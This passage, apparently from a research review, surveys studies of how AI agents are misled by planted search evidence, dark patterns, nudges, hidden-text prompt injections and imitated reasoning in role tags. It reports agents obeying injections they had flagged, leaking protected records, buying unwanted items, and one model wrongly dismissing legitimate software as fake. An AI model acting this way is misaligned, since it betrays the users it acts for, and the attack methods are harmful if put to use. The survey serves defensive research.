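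The models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are now old, and they were given only plain text, without the web address or page design that people use to judge a site. Preferring a passage that addresses the question is also not unreasonable. Wan and colleagues conclude that models neglect features people find important, but their evidence about people came from earlier studies of website credibility, and they did not ask anyone to judge their passages. They also asked the models to rate each passage's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. The ratings were only weakly related to which passages the models sided with, so here too a model's stated judgement poorly predicted its behaviour.

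### The name of the source

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated the source by using invented facts. A model saw two tables that disagreed about, say, a fictional person's nationality, and had to choose an answer. The researchers then named a source for each table and measured the change in the probability of the first answer:

source preference = P(first answer, sources named) − P(first answer, no sources)

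If the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.65 when the first table comes from a government agency and the second from a social media user, the preference for the agency is 0.15. On average, the 13 open-weight models ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. Schuster and colleagues invented an agency, and any attacker can do the same.

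Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model stated the same preference it had shown in its choices, but more strongly. In 38, the preference was significantly reversed. The researchers did not study human judgements, so their comparison with people relies on other research, which found, for instance, that people give men more credence, whereas most of the models slightly favoured women.

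*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) also found that models changed their answers more often when a suggested answer was attributed to human experts than when the same answer was attributed to friends or other language models. This happened whether the suggested answer was right or wrong.

### Planted evidence in papers and search results

An authoritative style misleads agents less than an authoritative name does. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had five agents check factual claims using search results, some of which the researchers had falsified in one of three styles. Agents that gave a verdict were wrong 54.8% of the time when the false passages read like neutral news reports, 42.4% when they were formal and full of citations, and 36.9% when they resembled rumours. If people would be most wary of the rumours, their suspicion would match the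 lowest error rate, but the plainest passages misled agents most often.

The researchers also planted fake papers in a citation database and asked agents for literature reviews. Agents opened fakes attributed to leading venues in 55.4% of runs, and fakes with invented venues and obvious anomalies in 26.4%. This is consistent with the idea that fakes people find more suspicious fool models less often, though the researchers again set the levels of plausibility themselves. The obvious fakes still worked on GPT-4o in 52.4% of runs. Newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were wrong about the claims less often but opened fake papers about as often as earlier models did.

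Zhan and colleagues also report that agents rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was cautious ("results suggest") as when it was confident (14.5% versus 6.8%). The percentages imply only about 15 true claims per model, so the gap amounts to roughly five verdicts. The finding needs a larger test before anyone concludes that agents penalise honest uncertainty.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, planted pages in the search results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. An attack succeeded if the agent recommended the attacker's product or service. Averaged over 13 models, success depended heavily on the method:

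| What the attacker planted | Success |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in the page's code | 0.3% |
| False evidence hidden in the page's code | 2.4% |
| A misleading search summary above a neutral page | 1.2% |
| One page that appears to come from an institution | 14.2% |
| Three apparently independent pages that agree | 24.8% |
| An authoritative page plus two that cite it | 37.2% |

Apparent agreement between sources was especially effective against Gemini 3 Flash. One planted page of this kind succeeded 39% of the time, two 55% and three 77%. Repeating a single institutional page made almost no difference, but Schuster and colleagues found that repetition alone could make models prefer a less credible source. The results may differ because Schuster's models had to choose between two invented facts with no other information, while Chen's agent saw ten search results and could search again.

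The attacks' success rate also ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude's resistance came with false alarms in a further test on add-ons for OpenClaw, a real software agent. Even with untampered search results, it wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in 8 of 10 cases.

Chen and colleagues had a language model rate the credibility of the agent's final answers rather than the planted pages. Answers that promoted the attacker's product averaged 0.39 out of 1, compared with 0.79 for answers that did not. People might also find the corrupted answers odd, even if the planted pages had looked fine to them, but this has not yet been tested.

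*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) had six models and a group of non-experts follow the same procedure to rate the reliability of news outlets. It also compared the models' ratings with professional ones from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. Like the professionals, the models consistently flagged outlets associated with conspiracy theories and sensationalism. The models' ratings broadly matched human ones, but they relied on different criteria. An outlet that meets the models' criteria but not the human ones could therefore mislead a model while looking unreliable to a reader.

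## Manipulative web interfaces tested on people and agents alike

Several research teams have tested people and agents on the same web pages with the same dark patterns, which allows a more direct comparison than most of the evidence so far. These studies record who ends up with a subscription or an extra item that the task didn't call for. This is only a rough measure of suspicion, because people can avoid a manipulative design without finding it suspicious, or go along with it despite their suspicions.

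In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often 22 people noticed and avoided dark patterns. Averaged over 16 types of pattern, participants working alone avoided 72% but reported noticing none in 59% of the tasks. So in at least roughly three tasks out of ten, they must have avoided a pattern they had not noticed.

### Dark patterns on live shopping sites

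For *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that inserts a dark pattern into a live web page while someone is using it. The benchmark has 313 tasks on 55 sites, including Amazon and Domino's, and covers nine types of dark pattern. One pattern adds a $99.99-a-year membership unless the shopper selects "No, thanks". A language model drafted the code for each pattern, and a researcher corrected the code until the pattern looked like part of the site.

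The 29 participants were mostly young and well educated, with a median age of 25, and thought they were taking part in a simulated shopping study. Afterwards, 25 said they believed the pop-ups and offers came from the websites. Some described closing pop-ups by reflex without reading them, a habit that protects people from pop-ups but not from pre-ticked boxes.

Guo and colleagues also tested five agents. Three used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser Use, an open-source framework that lets a language model operate a browser. The other two were OpenAI's and Anthropic's own computer-use agents. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

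People avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns, and the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. The overall difference between people and agents was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Both groups almost always resisted a large, colourful button next to a plain one, and usually missed fees that appeared only after a click.

### A benchmark where agents do much worse

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, found that agents fell for dark patterns much more often than people did. Their benchmark has 600 tasks on websites that a language model generated and 100 on archived copies of real sites. The 200 participants, recruited online, did not know the study was about dark patterns. They fell for 31.0% of the patterns on the generated sites and 33.4% on the real ones. The six main agents fell for 59.6% to 78.5% on the generated sites and 55.0% to 71.4% on the real ones.

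Cuvin and colleagues also made versions of the generated sites without the dark patterns. The agents completed at least 98.7% of the tasks on these versions and never took the unwanted action, so the patterns caused the failures.

Larger models did worse. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the share of patterns that worked rose from 43.8% for the smallest model (3 billion parameters) to 73.7% for the largest (72 billion). Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse with more reasoning, falling for 38.5% of the patterns with a limit of 256 reasoning tokens, 57.7% with 2,048 and 71.2% with 16,384. For OpenAI's o3, the rate hardly changed with reasoning effort (67.2% to 70.2%).

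In one task, the agent had to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up warned that "Air Fryer B" would soon be gone. With 256 tokens, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and chose another model. With 16,384 tokens it also closed the pop-up, but later reasoned that the message could be "a clue that it's a worthwhile product", and bought Air Fryer B.

Some of this trend probably reflects competence, because an agent that gets stuck before it reaches a dark pattern counts as not having fallen for it. With 256 tokens, Gemini completed only 16.4% of the tasks, so at least 45% of its attempts ended with neither the right result nor the unwanted one. With 16,384 tokens, that share was at most 29%. If no attempt counted as both, then among attempts that reached either result, Gemini fell for the pattern in 70%, 60% and 73% of cases as the limit rose, with no clear trend. GPT-5 fell for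 slightly fewer patterns than the older GPT-4o (70.8% versus 78.5%), so greater capability doesn't always make an agent more susceptible.

### Do the same types fool people and agents?

Neither team published a correlation between people and agents, but their rates for each type of pattern are enough to calculate one. The tables below show how often people and the GPT-5 agent fell for each type. Rank 1 is the type that worked most often, and the last column is the squared difference between the two ranks.

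| SusBench | People | GPT-5 | Ranks | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 82.4% | 91.4% | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Preselected options | 55.9% | 63.3% | 2, 2 | 0 |
| Trick wording | 53.3% | 57.1% | 3, 3 | 0 |
| Disguised ads | 40.0% | 31.0% | 4, 4 | 0 |
| Shaming | 14.7% | 6.1% | 5, 7 | 4 |
| Pop-up ads | 13.8% | 0% | 6, 8.5 | 6.25 |
| Fake social proof | 9.1% | 6.7% | 7, 6 | 1 |
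| Forced action | 8.3% | 8.6% | 8, 5 | 9 |
| False visual hierarchy | 0% | 0% | 9, 8.5 | 0.25 |
| Sum | | | | 20.5 |

| DECEPTICON (generated sites) | People | GPT-5 | Ranks | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | 54.5% | 62.5% | 1, 5 | 16 |
| Obstruction | 44.0% | 95.9% | 2, 1 | 1 |
| Forced action | 33.8% | 65.0% | 3, 4 | 1 |
| Misdirection | 23.3% | 50.9% | 4, 6 | 4 |
| Urgency | 22.7% | 76.8% | 5, 3 | 4 |
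| Social proof | 17.7% | 88.6% | 6, 2 | 16 |
| Sum | | | | 42 |

Spearman's rank correlation for n types is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

For SusBench this gives 1 − (6 × 20.5) / (9 × 80), or about 0.83. For DECEPTICON it gives 1 − (6 × 42) / (6 × 35), or −0.20. A positive value here means people and the agent share weak points, so it corresponds to a negative phi in the earlier example, where suspicious-looking attacks were the ones that failed.

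Choosing GPT-5 makes little difference. Across all agents, the correlation with people ranges from 0.78 to 0.93 in SusBench and from −0.20 to 0.26 in DECEPTICON.

However, six or nine points are too few to prove much. If the types were a random sample of dark patterns, rough 95% intervals would run from about 0.4 to 0.96 for SusBench and from −0.9 to 0.7 for DECEPTICON, so the intervals overlap. The SusBench correlation of 0.83 also depends heavily on hidden information, preselected options and trick wording, which fool nearly everyone more than half the time. Without these three types, it drops to about 0.41.

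The human ranks in DECEPTICON are uncertain too. The published standard errors of about 2 points per type would be right for 600 attempts at each type, but people made only about 600 attempts at the generated tasks in total. With around 100 attempts per type, the error is 4 or 5 points, enough to reorder urgency, misdirection and social proof. Using people's rates on the real sites instead of the generated ones changes the correlation with GPT-5 from −0.20 to 0.09. The gap on social proof, 17.7% against 88.6%, is far too large for sampling error to explain.

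These are also correlations across types, so a reviewer can't use them to predict which individual page will fool an agent. DECEPTICON's 100 real-site tasks would suit an item-level correlation, because people attempted each one about ten times on average, each agent attempted each one ten times, and nobody removed the tasks that agents passed. In SusBench, only about one person attempted each task.

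### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The results of SusBench and DECEPTICON differ mainly for the agents, and differences between the human participants probably don't explain much of that gap. SusBench tested students and other young adults in a meeting room, and DECEPTICON tested paid online participants, yet the two groups fell for almost the same share of patterns (32.5% and 31.0%). The studies used different mixes of patterns, so the match may be partly luck.

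DECEPTICON's agents did nearly as badly on copies of real sites, so the use of artificial sites is not the main reason either. But Cuvin and colleagues did not publish those results by type, so the low correlation may be specific to the artificial sites.

The way Cuvin and colleagues built the generated tasks could have favoured patterns that fool agents. A language model wrote each pattern and an agent then tried the task. The method allows the agent's attempt to guide a harder version, but they ran only one round, so this never happened. Human reviewers then discarded almost 70% of the 1,990 candidates because the pattern did not work properly, the task was impossible or the design was redundant. This filtering may have favoured strong patterns, though it's not obvious why those would be strong only against agents.

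How each benchmark defines its pattern types seems more important. DECEPTICON's "sneaking" category includes add-ons that a site has already selected, much like SusBench's preselected options. The results for these two types are almost identical, with people falling for 54.5% and 55.9%, and GPT-5 for 62.5% and 63.3%.

Social proof covers different situations in SusBench and DECEPTICON. In SusBench's example, a popularity claim promotes a free trial unrelated to the task, so the agent only has to decline. In DECEPTICON, such claims can be attached to one of the products the agent must choose between. When the user has asked for "the best" product, popularity is at least weak evidence, and an agent with little other information may use it. The high rate for social proof may therefore mean that agents believe what a page says about a product more readily than people do, rather than that they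 give in to social pressure.

The task in Tang and colleagues' study supports this reading. Participants and agents had to buy paper plates, and one product carried the label "300+ bought in past month". None of the six agents chose it, and neither did any participant working alone. Agents in the study often picked the first or cheapest suitable item, so they could decide without relying on the label.

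The benchmarks also score attempts differently. Guo and colleagues left out attempts in which the agent never responded to the pattern, which were 6% to 13% of the total. Cuvin and colleagues included them, which lowers the rate for agents that often get stuck. This difference makes the gap between the benchmarks look smaller than it is.

### What an agent receives from the page

SusBench's results for two types of advertisement show how much the format of the input can matter. Anthropic's computer-use agent receives only screenshots. Browser Use also gives the model information from the page's code and draws a box around each element it can click. Guo and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in both:

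| Fell for | People | Claude Sonnet 4, screenshots only | Claude Sonnet 4, with page code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up ads | 13.8% | 34.5% | 6.9% |
| Disguised ads | 40.0% | 16.1% | 53.3% |

Successful pop-ups often had a faint close button in one corner. People and screenshot-only agents could miss it, but Browser Use found it in the code and drew a box around it. The same boxes could mislead the model about disguised ads. On the Starbucks site, for example, a fake button near the real checkout button had the word "Advertisement" in small print above it. Browser Use drew a box around the fake button but not the label, so the button looked like any other control.

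Each of these percentages comes from only about 30 attempts, and no difference between two agents on a single type remained significant after Guo and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. But OpenAI's agent, which also uses only screenshots, had exactly the same rates as Anthropic's on both types of ad. The two Claude agents also had different instructions, so the input format may not explain the whole difference between them.

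A reviewer can judge how obvious the label or close button on such a page is to a person, but can't use that judgement to predict the failure of an agent whose software has singled out a different part of the page. The screenshot-only agents also failed differently from people, falling for more pop-ups but fewer disguised ads.

Input format also mattered in DECEPTICON. The open-weight model GLM-4.5V fell for 65% of the patterns when it received screenshots with numbered elements, and 45% when it received only the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page that screen readers use. On a sample of 60 tasks, the screenshot-only agents from Anthropic and OpenAI fell for 46.6% and 41.7%. These rates were much lower than those of the main agents and not far above the screenshot-only agents' rates in SusBench (37.6% and 36.3%).

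This suggests part of the conflict between the benchmarks comes from the agents they tested. But the two agents also failed outright on 27.6% and 38.3% of those tasks, and excluding these failures, roughly as SusBench does, could raise their rates to as much as 64% and 68%. Browser Use doesn't explain the conflict either, because with o3 it still fell for 59.6% of DECEPTICON's patterns, including 60% of those using social proof.

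### Similar failures for different reasons

Tang and colleagues built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, and studied why people and agents fell for them. Four of the six agents were general-purpose models running in Browser Use (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), and the other two were commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Claude's computer-use agent. Each human participant did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight.

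The hardest patterns for people were often hard for the agents too. Only 33% of participants unticked the consent box for personalised advertising, and only 25% refused to subscribe to a service that shared their data. All four general-purpose models failed both tests. The two commercial agents stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which Tang and colleagues attribute to rules about sensitive actions.

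People mostly failed by skimming for anything that stood out, or by accepting a demand to register out of habit, since many sites make one. Agents more often treated the manipulation as irrelevant to the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both mentioned the advertising checkbox in their reasoning, but left it ticked because the task did not require them to change it.

People and agents differed most clearly when a site secretly added a second pack of paper towels to the basket. Seventy percent of participants compared the basket with what they had meant to buy and removed the extra pack. All four general-purpose models continued to checkout and paid for both packs, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had noticed the duplicate.

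These findings rest on only one recorded outcome per agent for each pattern and about 11 people working alone on each. Avoidance is also a debatable measure in some tasks. For example, the only way to avoid the data-sharing subscription was to abandon the task, so an agent that followed the user's instruction automatically failed. The agents' successes were often accidental, since none explicitly recognised more than six of the 16 patterns but all avoided more than six.

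DECEPTICON also reports a gap between recognizing a trick and avoiding it. When Cuvin and colleagues asked GPT-5 to look for dark patterns, it identified the right one at least once in 69% of tasks, yet as an agent it fell for 70.8% of them. If both figures cover the same tasks, it fell for a kind of trick it could identify when asked in at least about 40% of its attempts. In another case, a model called a double negative deceptive, correctly worked out that agreeing would allow data sharing, and then agreed.

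Warning agents about a dark pattern helped only partly. Cuvin and colleagues told four models which kind of pattern was on the site and how to avoid it, to simulate a perfect detector. The models still fell for 39% to 50% of the patterns. In a separate test, changing the web address in GLM-4.5V's instructions made no real difference. The model fell for 66.7% of the patterns when the address was "shoppingwebsite.com" and 65.0% when it was "evilwebsitetryingtotrickyou.com". Most people would surely find the second address suspicious, though nobody tested this.

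### Nudges and the effect of more reasoning

A nudge steers a choice without removing any options, for example by setting a default, and it need not be deceptive. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, compared 14 models with human data from an earlier experiment. In the experiment, players choose between baskets containing different numbers of prizes. The numbers start hidden, and players lose points for each one they reveal, so a good player reveals just enough of them before choosing.

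People took the game's default basket 88% of the time, compared with 51% when it was not marked as the default. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and two other models took the default every time. The default was usually a good basket, so taking it was not necessarily a mistake. It raised the average human score from 161 to 175 points and nearly every model's to between 175 and 179.

Suggestions are a better test of harmful influence because the game picked the suggested basket at random. People accepted 35% of suggestions that came before their first choice and 25% of those that came after it. Many models accepted significantly more, including 42% to 77% of the later suggestions. Most models scored below people. Two models accepted only 7% and 13% of the later suggestions, even though timing did not affect a suggestion's quality.

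The strongest reasoning models, including GPT-5 and o3, did not differ significantly from people on defaults, suggestions or highlighted information. Reasoning seems to have been important, since GPT-5 accepted 99% of defaults with minimal reasoning but fewer than people did with a medium amount. The extra reasoning made the defaults task more than 100 times as expensive to run.

The game is a text table with a known score for every choice, so it can't show how large these effects would be on a shopping site. Its results also don't mean that people and models respond to different cues. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026), whose *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* tests agents on consumer choices, report that image edits designed to shift the preferences of vision-language models also influence people.

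More reasoning helped in this game but seemed to hurt Gemini in DECEPTICON, which may be because the kinds of influence differ. In the game, a model that reasons longer can work out whether the default is worth taking. On a shopping page, it often can't check whether a product is really popular or about to sell out, so longer reasoning gives it more chances to treat the page's claim as evidence. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found both effects in one study. With high reasoning, agents were much less likely to follow a default and more likely to follow social influence.

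## Instructions injected into what a model reads

A dark pattern influences a choice the user asked the agent to make, such as which air fryer to buy, whereas an injected instruction gives the agent a different task. For example, an agent asked to summarise a web page may find an instruction there to upload a private file, and follow it. A person would know that the instruction came from whoever wrote the page and carried no authority. A language model has more trouble recognising this because of how it receives text.

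A model receives all its text as one sequence of tokens, in which special markers called role tags show who produced each part. Ye and colleagues distinguish five roles: system (the developer's instructions), user (the user's messages), reasoning (the model's own earlier reasoning), assistant (the answer the user sees) and tool (outside content the model's tools have fetched, such as web pages). System text outranks the user's messages, and the model should treat tool text as information, never as instructions. No separate channel enforces this ranking. Tool text passes through the same layers as the user's request, so training has to teach the model to treat the two differently.

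### Text that only the model can see

An attacker can avoid human suspicion entirely by hiding the instruction from people, for instance in white type on a white page. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Easily Fooled?*, put a trivial sum in a PDF file, with a line above it telling the model to skip the question and give a particular answer. The line was black in one version of the file and white in another. For one multiple-choice question, they tried five different wrong answers in each colour:

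| Model | Obeyed the white line | Obeyed the black line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| o3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The test is tiny and the models are old, so only the large differences are informative. GPT-4o obeyed the lines in both colours. The two DeepSeek models obeyed most of the black lines and none of the white ones, perhaps because the software that processed the file didn't pass on the white text. When the researchers gave the models screenshots of two of the files, none of the models could read the white text. Hidden text therefore reaches a model only if the software extracts it from the file. Extraction tools also differ, and Murray (2025) found in *PhantomLint* that ChatGPT still receives some hidden text that a common tool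 skips.

A reader would probably find the black line odd and see nothing to judge in the white version. If so, DeepSeek-V3 failed on all five suspicious-looking files and on none of the five that looked clean, so phi is +1, the opposite of what a reviewer would hope for. For GPT-4o, phi is undefined because all ten attacks succeeded. The words were the same in both colours, so a suspicion score has to be based on how the page looks to people, not on the text alone.

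Automatic checks have the same problem. Murray points out that a detector that reads only the extracted text can't distinguish a paper that openly discusses injections from one that conceals an injection. His tool therefore turns the suspect part of the page into a picture, reads the words back from the picture, and reports any suspicious text that is in the file but not in the picture. The tool found hidden instructions in research preprints, CVs, theses, a book chapter and blog posts. Almost all of those in CVs were requests for the model to recommend the candidate. One preprint contained an instruction meant to expose reviewers who used a language model to write their review.

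### Hidden text in real résumés

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés for text that software can extract but people can't see. Their detector flagged 2,030, or about 1%. In the collection that goes back furthest, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025.

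Zhang and colleagues' own checks suggest that their estimate could be too high or too low, although they call it a conservative lower bound. They estimate that about 14% of the résumés this detector flagged were false alarms. They also reviewed only 100 of the 61,151 résumés that two detectors had both passed as clean. They found no hidden text in those 100, but that would not be surprising even if as many as 3% of the 61,151 contained some.

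In more than 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text consisted only of extra skills, work experience or other job-related content, not instructions. Some examples date from 2019, when the likely target was keyword-matching software. Based on the published percentages, about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained a hidden instruction to a language model. Only these would count as prompt injection under the definition used for agents.

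A hidden list of skills would look normal in visible type. Two general-purpose injection detectors, which look for suspicious wording, caught only 5% and 7% of a test set of manipulated résumés. A person reading the extracted text would probably do little better, because such a list is suspicious only for being hidden. The study measured how common the practice is and did not test whether it improved anyone's chances of getting a job.

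### How a model identifies who is speaking

People miss an injection when its text is hidden, but that doesn't explain why a model follows it. Ye and colleagues attribute the model's behavior to role confusion, in which the model infers who is speaking from how the text sounds and gives the text that speaker's authority, even if the tags indicate a different speaker.

To measure this, they needed to separate the effect of the tags from the effect of style. In real conversations the two always go together, since text inside user tags also sounds like a user. They therefore took 250 passages of ordinary text, mostly from the web, and made five copies of each, one inside each role's tags. The words were identical in every copy, so only the tags could reveal the role. They ran the copies through a model, recorded its internal activity at each token, and trained a simple linear classifier, called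 a probe, to work out from this activity which tags surrounded the token. The probe's output for the reasoning role is called CoTness, after "chain of thought":

CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | hₜ)

Here hₜ is the model's internal activity at token t, usually taken from a middle layer. Userness is the same measure for the user role.

The probe had learned only from tags, but it still worked without them. Ye and colleagues tested it on a conversation about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning scored 85% for CoTness with the correct tags and 83% with no tags. When they put the entire conversation inside user tags, the reasoning still scored 85% for CoTness and only 2% for Userness. The probe must therefore have learned to detect something in the model that responds to style as well as to tags.

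The same thing happened when a user's words appeared inside a tool result, which is the arrangement that matters most for agents. Across four models, real users' messages scored 76% to 88% for Userness even inside tool tags, and the probe never assigned the tool role a probability above 20%.

These scores show what a classifier can find in a model's activity, which may not be what guides the model's behaviour. The attack experiments test whether role confusion affects what models do.

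### Absurd arguments and a change of style

Ye and colleagues' main attack adds a passage that imitates the model's reasoning and concludes that a forbidden request is acceptable. They tested it with 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models. Without the passage, the models complied with at most 4% of the requests. With it, they complied with about 60% on average, and the GPT-5 models complied with 17% to 52%. The attack also worked on agents summarising a web page. Ordinary injected commands to upload a private file succeeded 0% to 2% of the time on all but one model, where the rate was 26%. Adding the imitated reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

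The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Passages with plausible justifications succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 60% for passages with absurd ones, such as making permission depend on the colour of the user's shirt. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't examine the argument because it treats the passage as a conclusion it has already reached.

Rewriting the passages in ordinary prose cut success from 61% to 10% and lowered their average CoTness from 79% to 29%. The models' genuine reasoning averaged 68%, less than the original passages. On one model, replacing a two-word phrase cut success from 61% to 42%. The probe's reading could also depend on whether a word's token included the space before it, which no reader would notice.

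These results suggest that people and models respond to different features. Most people would notice that a justification was absurd, but the absurdity barely affected the models, whereas the change of style, which people might hardly notice, cut success to a sixth. However, Ye and colleagues collected no suspicion ratings, so the claims about people are inferences and may be partly wrong. The imitation reasoning is clipped and fragmentary, and someone who came across it in the middle of a web page might find it stranger than the same argument in normal prose. If so, the more suspicious version would also be the more successful one, and phi would be positive instead of near zero.

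Imitating reasoning is an unusual attack, but Ye and colleagues' 1,000 trials used ordinary injected commands, and success rose from 2% to 70% as Userness increased. For these trials, they wrote 212 templates around one fixed command, varying the layout and the stated source of the text. Templates that said the text came from the user made up 24% of the set, but all of the top 5% by Userness. A reader would probably find it odd for a web page to announce that the next sentence comes from the user, so the feature that misleads the model may again be one that alerts people.

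The 1,000 trials reuse the same 212 templates, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,000 unrelated trials would. In a similar analysis of the imitation reasoning, success rose from 9% to 90% as CoTness increased. But that analysis pooled the original passages with the rewritten ones, and much of the rise must reflect the difference between those two sets.

### Tags still matter on some newer models

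Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026), in *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, tested similar attacks on newer open-weight models and found that tags can matter as much as style. They planted text in a business document that an agent had to summarise. The text aimed either to open the agent's computer to an attacker or to insert a vulnerability into a software project. They wrote it in three styles, with and without reasoning tags around it, and ran each version 100 times per model, half for each goal:

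| Style of the planted text | MiniMax-M2.5: tags / no tags | GLM-5.2: tags / no tags |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| The target model's own reasoning | 46% / 9% | 8% / 1% |
| The other model's reasoning | 17% / 4% | 1% / 0% |

As in Ye and colleagues' experiments, text that sounded like reasoning worked where plain instructions failed. But it rarely worked without the tags. Ye and colleagues' untagged imitation had fooled an earlier MiniMax model 74% of the time in a chat setting. Newer training may have weakened the effect of style alone, though the models' tasks in the two studies were also very different.

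Style may not explain all of the difference between the rows either. Illendula and colleagues took the reasoning text from a record of the model carrying out the attacker's task, so the text contained a worked-out plan as well as a familiar style. They acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

The agents usually warned the user about ordinary planted instructions, which didn't work, but not about planted text that imitated reasoning and had tags, which did. In every condition, at least 82% of the summaries mentioned the ordinary instructions, while between 68% and 100% left out the tagged imitation of reasoning. These figures include runs in which the attack failed, so leaving the text out of a summary does not mean the agent had obeyed it.

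### Flagging an injection and following it anyway

An agent that recognises an injection may still follow it, much as agents on scam sites sometimes identified the fraud and then paid. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures, on the same pages, both whether agents recognise injections and whether they follow them. It contains 38,675 pairs of web pages, each pair identical except for an injection in one page. Most of the injections come from live websites that a browsing agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026.

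In one test, models read a page and said whether it contained an injection. In a separate test, fifteen models carried out a user's task on the attacked page, and another language model judged whether they had followed the injection. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model also flagged that page in the detection test.

This figure needs a baseline, because a model that flags nearly everything will also have flagged whatever it follows. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, flagged 69% of the harmless pages. The test used equal numbers of attacked and harmless pages, so the published results are enough to calculate how many attacked pages each model flagged:

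share of attacks flagged = 2 × accuracy − 1 + false alarm rate

For Claude Sonnet 5 this is 2 × 0.886 − 1 + 0.210, or about 98%. The average over the fifteen models is about 79%, so the models flagged the injections they followed (74%) almost as often as they flagged injections in general. The comparison is rough because models that follow more injections count for more in the 74%, but it suggests that a model's answer in the detection test poorly predicts whether it will follow a particular injection.

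The models also failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, compared with 1.97% for GPT-5.5. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, missed and followed the injection on 18.95% of pages.

The criterion for "followed" seems loose. In another part of the study, Chen and colleagues fixed the attacker's goal in advance and checked whether the agent's answer or actions achieved it. By that standard, the original injections succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 on 2.05% of 1,024 tasks. In many of the 19.74% of cases, the model may therefore have complied only partly, in ways that would have gained the attacker little.

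That low rate rose when an automated attacker revised each injection up to 63 times, using feedback from the agent's failures. It reached 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five agents. Nobody has measured whether people find the revised injections more or less suspicious than the originals.

As with scam sites, evidence from within a single run is more direct than evidence from a separate test. Illendula and colleagues tested whether models would reveal customer records they were instructed to protect. In some outputs, the model noted that an attack was probably under way but still disclosed the protected data in its reasoning. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B. It examined 634 steps in which an agent had encountered an injection and a probe had detected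 signs of it in the agent's internal activity. In 47.0% of these steps, the agent explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, it did not discuss the risk at all.

### Recognition and compliance inside the model

If recognising an attack and complying with it are separate processes, researchers should be able to find them in different parts of a model. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for them in five models, each of which had to act as a customer service agent and answer only questions about one company. Some of the 300 test messages tried to make the model abandon this role.

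Most of the detailed results come from Qwen3-4B, a small model with 36 layers that process the text in turn. A probe could tell attacks from harmless messages with at least 80% accuracy at every layer. Wen and colleagues used activation patching to find where the model's response could still be changed. In a run where the model was about to comply, they replaced its internal activity at one layer, at the last token of the prompt, with the average activity from runs in which it had resisted. They then checked whether the model resisted.

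Replacing the activity in the first 18 layers had little effect. From layer 19 the effect grew quickly, and at layer 24 the replacement reversed about 90% of cases. For messages that the model sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted, the replacement raised the chance of resistance from 57% to 93%. Average activity from runs in which the model had complied left it almost unchanged at 54%, so the effect was not just due to the replacement coming from different messages. In the other four models, the effect was also small in the early layers and peaked in roughly the final third.

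Wen and colleagues summarise this as a model that "knows early" and "acts late", but the first half of that claim is weaker than it sounds. When they disguised the attacks by replacing letters with similar-looking numbers, a detector at layer 1 caught only 13.3% of them, while one at layer 24 caught them all. Layer 1 apparently registers typical attack vocabulary rather than recognising the attack itself. Layer 24 may not be where the model makes its decision either, since the relevant signal has already built up over earlier layers.

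The result is also much weaker outside the original setting. On two more varied public collections of injections, the replacement reversed only about 12% of cases, though the late layers still had the most influence. The recognition-action gap matters most for reasoning models and agents, but the replacement had less effect in reasoning models, and changing a single token did not control what agents did over many steps.

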